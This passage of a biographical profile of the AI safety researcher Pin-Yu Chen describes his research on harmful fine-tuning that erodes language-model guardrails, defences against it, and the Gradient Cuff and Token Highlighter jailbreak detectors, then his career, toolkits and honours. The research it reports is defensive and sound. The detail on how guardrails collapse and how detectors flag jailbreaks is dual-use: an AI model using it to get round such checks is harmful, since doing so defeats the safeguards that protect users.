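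The hardest test involved fine-tuning a small Llama model only on harmful examples. Afterward, only 3.27 percent of its answers to one standard set of harmful requests were safe. Filtering the data raised that share to 79.23 percent, and the new method raised it to 89.42 percent, close to the original model's 90.19 percent. With a weaker guardrail, the share of safe answers fell by almost 23 points with filtering and by less than four with the new method.

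Safe LoRA scored 3.88 percent in the same test, barely better than no defence. When the team mixed mathematics problems with some harmful examples and some trusted safe ones, it reached 97.12 percent. Chen is an author of both methods, so the test isn't independent, but the result counts against his earlier work. SEAL, another defence he co-wrote, learns which training examples to discard and scored only 15.77 percent on the mixed data.

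*Shape it Up!* also guarantees that the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers can't exceed the original model's rate plus √(2ε) plus the guardrail's worst miss rate, where ε is the average distance between the two models over a whole answer. At ε = 0.02, the √(2ε) term alone allows the rate to rise by 20 percentage points. At ε = 0.5 it allows a rise of 100 points, so the guarantee no longer limits anything. Like the certificates for large image classifiers, the guarantee is sound but may be too loose to be much use.

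Some loss of safety may be unavoidable in fine-tuning. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derived limits on how well two kinds of safety-aware fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding ability, and checked them with numerical experiments. Dataset similarity is one factor in their theory.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) directly tested how the similarity between safety-training data and later fine-tuning data affects a model's guardrails, in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, which Chen lists as a 2026 paper at the ACL language-technology conference. Companies rarely publish their alignment data, so the team did its own safety training on a base Llama-2-7B model. It made several versions, using the 5,000 safety examples most like the fine-tuning data, the 5,000 least like it, or a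 random 5,000. The team measured similarity by how close two examples were in a model's internal representation.

Before fine-tuning, all the versions gave harmful answers to about 7 percent of test requests. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate rose to 44.67 percent for the version with the most similar safety data and 39.67 percent for the one with the least similar. When the team also mixed safe examples into the fine-tuning data, the rates were 27.67 and 17.33 percent, so the gap widened from five points to about ten.

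The pattern did not hold when the team fine-tuned on 100 purely harmful examples without any other defence. There, the least similar safety data did slightly worse, at 69.67 against 67.00 percent. Quantity also mattered at least as much as similarity. A model trained on all 7,774 safety examples reached only 32.33 percent after fine-tuning on Alpaca, better than any of the 5,000-example versions.

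Hsiung and colleagues advise providers to choose the aligned model whose safety data least resembles the customer's data. They also advise keeping safety data secret so that attackers can't imitate it. That is reasonable security advice, but it is in tension with Chen's call for open science.

### Tsung-Yi Ho and a jailbreak detector

Some of Chen's partnerships from the image years continued. Luca Daniel of MIT, who had worked on CNN-Cert, co-authored "Large Language Models can become Strong Self-Detoxifiers" (2025). That paper, led by Ching-Yun Ko, is about getting a model to reduce the toxic language in its own output. Chen's most frequent partner in language-model safety has been Tsung-Yi Ho of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They have written at least 20 papers together since 2023, including RADAR and the similarity study.

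One of these, a 2024 paper whose first author was Xiaomeng Hu, presents a jailbreak detector called Gradient Cuff. As Chen describes it, the detector runs a prompt through the model several times and flags it if more than half of the answers are refusals. Otherwise, it makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and measures how sharply the share of refusals changes.

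A jailbreak depends on its exact wording, so small changes quickly lower the share from a high value, whereas for ordinary prompts it stays close to 1. Suppose a small change lowers the share from 0.98 to 0.96 for a cooking question and from 0.9 to 0.4 for a jailbreak. The slope is 25 times as steep for the jailbreak, so the detector flags it. The detector's designers set the threshold by testing harmless prompts and choosing how many false alarms to accept.

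A count of refusals has no gradient to compute, so Gradient Cuff uses zeroth-order optimization for defence, the same method ZOO used for attacks. This is the clearest case of Chen's older tools carrying over to language models.

Chen compared seven defences against six kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna-7B, an open model with middling safety training. Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter, another method by Hu, Chen and Ho, gave the best balance between stopping jailbreaks and keeping answers useful. One rival stopped more jailbreaks but cut the model's usefulness score by more than half. Gradient Cuff is slow because it must run the model many times for each prompt. Token Highlighter needs much less computation. It finds the words that push the model hardest towards agreeing and weakens their influence. The six attacks were standard ones, not designed to beat these particular defences, and research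 on image classifiers has shown that a defence can look much weaker once attackers adapt to it.

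## Posts, honours and professional service

Chen did this research at IBM, which he seems to have joined between September 2016 and June 2017. *Multilayer Spectral Graph Clustering via Convex Layer Aggregation* (Chen and Hero, 2016), from that September, lists only a Michigan address. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Graph Laplacian Regularizer* (Chen and Liu, 2017), from the following June, lists Chen in the AI Foundations group at IBM's Watson research center. The earlier date is less certain because authors sometimes give the address where they did the work, even after moving.

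His first IBM papers were still about networks. The one with Sijia Liu concerns noisy measurements at the nodes of a graph. A common way to reduce the noise is to find values close to the measurements while penalizing differences between linked nodes. Chen and Liu found that the best penalty size jumps abruptly as the noise grows, so an intermediate setting is often a poor choice. That August, Chen and Hero (2017) published a longer version of their clustering paper and noted that Chen had done the work at Michigan.

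In October 2018 Chen was a research staff member, according to O'Reilly, and he still had that title on 7 October 2021, when he gave a talk listed in Taiwan AI Academy's *Making AI Trustworthy*. When he gave another talk on 27 October 2022, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications described him in *AI Model Inspector* as both "Principal Research Staff Member" and "principal research scientist", which are probably two names for the same grade. He was therefore promoted between the two talks, but neither source gives the date. By the second talk he had also moved to IBM's Trusted AI Group.

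By August 2026 Chen was also a manager, according to his biography for a webinar that October. In a 2025 article about him, the University of Michigan called him only a principal research scientist, which suggests that the management job is recent.

The biographies also show how his research focus changed. In 2018 his stated focus was adversarial machine learning and the robustness of neural networks. By 2024, when he spoke at the Trustworthy AI Workshop, it was adversarial machine learning "for robustness and safety". In 2026 it was "AI safety and robustness".

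### Work with MIT and Rensselaer

Chen has two long-standing roles in IBM's partnerships with universities. One is as a principal investigator at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where researchers from IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology share projects. He leads projects there and is responsible for their results. The 2022 talk announcement called him "PI of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab", which could suggest that he ran the lab, but the lab's own profile says he is the investigator on some of its projects. CNN-Cert, which has three authors from MIT and two from IBM, is an example of this kind of collaboration. Liu spent his three years at IBM in the same lab.

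By October 2021, Chen was chief scientist of IBM's AI research collaboration with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a university in Troy, New York. A chief scientist normally sets the direction of the research, but none of Chen's biographies describes his duties.

His co-authors at Rensselaer include Lirong Xia and Jianxi Gao. With Xia and others, he published a 2023 article on designing voting rules that are fair and keep votes private. With Gao and others, he published *Network Properties Determine Neural Network Performance* in 2024 and a 2026 article on using graph properties to choose a neural network's design. The papers with Gao connect the two halves of his career more directly than his early work on network attacks does, because they apply network science to neural networks. His publication list doesn't show which papers came out of the formal collaboration.

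Chen's website lists 275 conference and workshop papers and 72 journal and magazine articles. Of the 275 papers, 257 date from 2017 or later, or about 26 a year. Nobody does most of the work on that many papers, and Chen is a middle or last author on many of them, so the totals are better evidence of how many people he works with than of how much he has done himself. Some of his collaborators are students. In National Taiwan University's *Chung-Ting Tsai*, an electrical engineering student on an internship at IBM thanks "my mentor Pin-Yu".

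### Toolkits and books

Chen's biographies accurately say that his research "contributes to" several of IBM's open-source toolkits, but he didn't create the best known of them, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Mathieu Sinn and his team at IBM's Dublin laboratory created it, according to InfoconDB's *Mathieu Sinn*. IBM Research describes it as a Python library for attacking models, defending them, certifying their robustness and detecting altered inputs. It works with neural networks and simpler models, such as decision trees.

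Chen and his co-authors supplied methods for the toolbox, which his website links to three of their papers: ZOO, the second CLEVER paper and EAD, a 2018 attack. EAD searches for an adversarial example while keeping down both the sum of the squared pixel changes and the sum of their absolute sizes. Suppose one attack changes a single pixel value by 0.5 and another changes 25 values by 0.1 each. The squared changes add up to 0.25 in both cases, but the absolute changes add up to 0.5 in the first and 2.5 in the second. The first therefore scores better under EAD, which tends to concentrate its changes in fewer places. With such attacks in a shared library, developers can test a model against them without writing the code again.

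AI Explainability 360 is a toolkit of methods for explaining a model's decisions. Chen is one of 20 authors on the 2020 article that introduced it, but the names are in alphabetical order, so his third place doesn't indicate how much he contributed. His contribution to the contrastive explanations method, which the toolkit includes, is clearer because he and Amit Dhurandhar were equal first authors on the 2018 paper about it.

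A contrastive explanation covers what is missing from an input as well as what is there. For example, a handwritten 4 is a 4 partly because no line closes its top, and adding one could turn it into a 9. The method looks for the smallest addition that would change the model's answer, which is almost the same problem as finding an adversarial example. Chen made this connection in his 2022 talk, presenting explanation as one use of attack methods.

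In-Context Explainability 360 appears only in his 2026 biography. As its name suggests, it deals with how the text given to a language model affects the answer. Of Chen's own methods, Token Highlighter, the word-by-word jailbreak defence, most obviously fits this subject.

Chen has written two textbooks, one with Hsieh (Elsevier, 2022) and one with Liu (Springer, 2025). He also edited *Federated Learning: Theory and Practice* (2024) with Lam Nguyen and Trong Nghia Hoang. In federated learning, several organisations or devices train a shared model without handing over their data, which helps with privacy but makes it harder to notice a participant who is sabotaging the model. Chen had studied such sabotage in a 2020 paper on planting hidden faults through several participants at once.

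By the time Chen wrote the 2022 book, its subject had grown well beyond attacks. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning* (Chen, 2021), a lecture for a summer school in Taipei, covered attacks, defences, verification and model reprogramming. Reprogramming makes a trained model do a different job by changing its inputs and leaving the model as it is. Chen had published a version for black-box models with Yun-Yun Tsai and Tsung-Yi Ho in 2020, so his partnership with Ho began before either of them worked on jailbreaks.

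### Honours

IBM had named Chen a Master Inventor by October 2021, and it has also given him a Corporate Technical Award for trustworthy AI. Two of his papers won the Pat Goldberg Memorial Best Paper Award, an internal IBM research prize. Both papers are about designing molecules, whereas outside bodies have honoured his work on robustness and safety.

The 2022 prize went to *Accelerating Antimicrobial Discovery with Controllable Deep Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics*, a 2021 article by a team led by Payel Das. Chen was the tenth of 15 authors. The team used AI to propose new peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible antibiotics, then tested candidates in the laboratory.

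He had a larger part in *Optimizing Molecules using Efficient Queries from Property Evaluations* (2022), which won in 2023. He and Das were its corresponding authors, the ones who answer for a paper after publication. The method starts from a known molecule and looks for a similar one with better properties:

1. An autoencoder turns the molecule into a list of numbers.
2. The search nudges those numbers in random directions and checks how the predicted properties change.
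3. It moves the numbers in a direction that improves the properties, turns them back into a molecule and repeats.

The programs that predict a molecule's properties may return only a value, without a gradient, so the search uses zeroth-order optimization. The method closely resembles AutoZOOM, but it looks for a useful drug instead of an image that a classifier will mislabel. This is good evidence that the technique has uses beyond attacking models.

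His most prominent honour from outside IBM is the 2023 Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives to outstanding young AI scientists. Earlier winners include Terry Winograd in 1971 and Andrew Ng in 2009. Smith (2023) reported the choice on 8 June in *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2023 award winners*.

IJCAI (2023) honoured Chen for turning trust, robustness and safety into "rigorous algorithmic procedures and computable metrics". The phrase fits CNN-Cert and CLEVER well, although "rigorous" is somewhat strong for CLEVER, whose scores can be too high. "Safety" can't refer to the study of how fine-tuning damages safety training, which Chen and his co-authors released in October 2023, four months after the announcement. Bo Li, who won the previous year, also works on robustness and had written several papers with Chen, including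 the one on sabotage in federated learning. Two such awards in a row suggest that the subject had become central to AI research by then.

The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, made Chen a Fellow in its class of 2025 "for contributions to machine learning robustness and AI safety". The IEEE Computer Society (2024) announced this on 19 December 2024. The IEEE accepted 338 of 1,058 nominations for that class.

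Chen then received the 2024 Industry Young Professional Leadership Award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society. The IEEE Signal Processing Society (2025) published the result in January, and the University of Michigan dates the announcement at the society's Hyderabad conference to 11 April. The stated reason was his "research and industry impact" in the same two areas.

That reason is a little odd for this award. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Nominate a Colleague! Nominations Open for 2024 IEEE SPS Awards* describes the prize as being for young members in industry whose service, leadership and volunteer efforts have helped the profession. The citation mentions none of these. The award was also new, and the society's *Industry Young Professional Leadership Award* listed only one earlier winner, Yang Lei, for 2023. It is a real distinction, but it has a shorter history than the IJCAI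 award and is weaker evidence of how other researchers rate his results.

Smaller honours include a runner-up prize for best paper at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. ZOO was a finalist for best paper at the 2017 workshop where it appeared.

### Editing, reviewing and teaching

Chen has done plenty of the service that the leadership award is meant to recognise. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, named him a best reviewer in 2017, his first year of publishing on adversarial examples. He has since served as an area chair or senior programme committee member for NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and PAKDD, all conferences on AI or data mining. People in these roles oversee the reviewers for a batch of papers and recommend which papers to accept.

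His 2024 biography mentioned one editorial board, that of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. By 2026 he had added three: *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing*, *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* and *IEEE Access*. Two names are wrong in his 2026 biography, which lists *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as an IEEE journal and has "Pattern Recognition" in place of "Pattern Analysis". *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* published his and Hero's theorem on spectral clustering in 2015. He has also been a guest editor, and the dblp bibliography lists a 2024 guest editorial he wrote with Shih-Hsu Huang, Stjepan Picek and Chip-Hong Chang.

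He has taught mostly through conference tutorials, which introduce a subject to researchers from other areas. He gave 16 between 2018 and 2026, at eight conferences, and organised several workshops on adversarial machine learning. Four of the tutorials were at ICASSP, the signal processing conference where he had presented his community-detection work as a student. He is also a Distinguished Lecturer of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. The Signal Processing Society scheduled his webinar for 21 October 2026, with half an hour for fine-tuning risks, jailbreaks, prompt engineering and the detection of AI-generated content.
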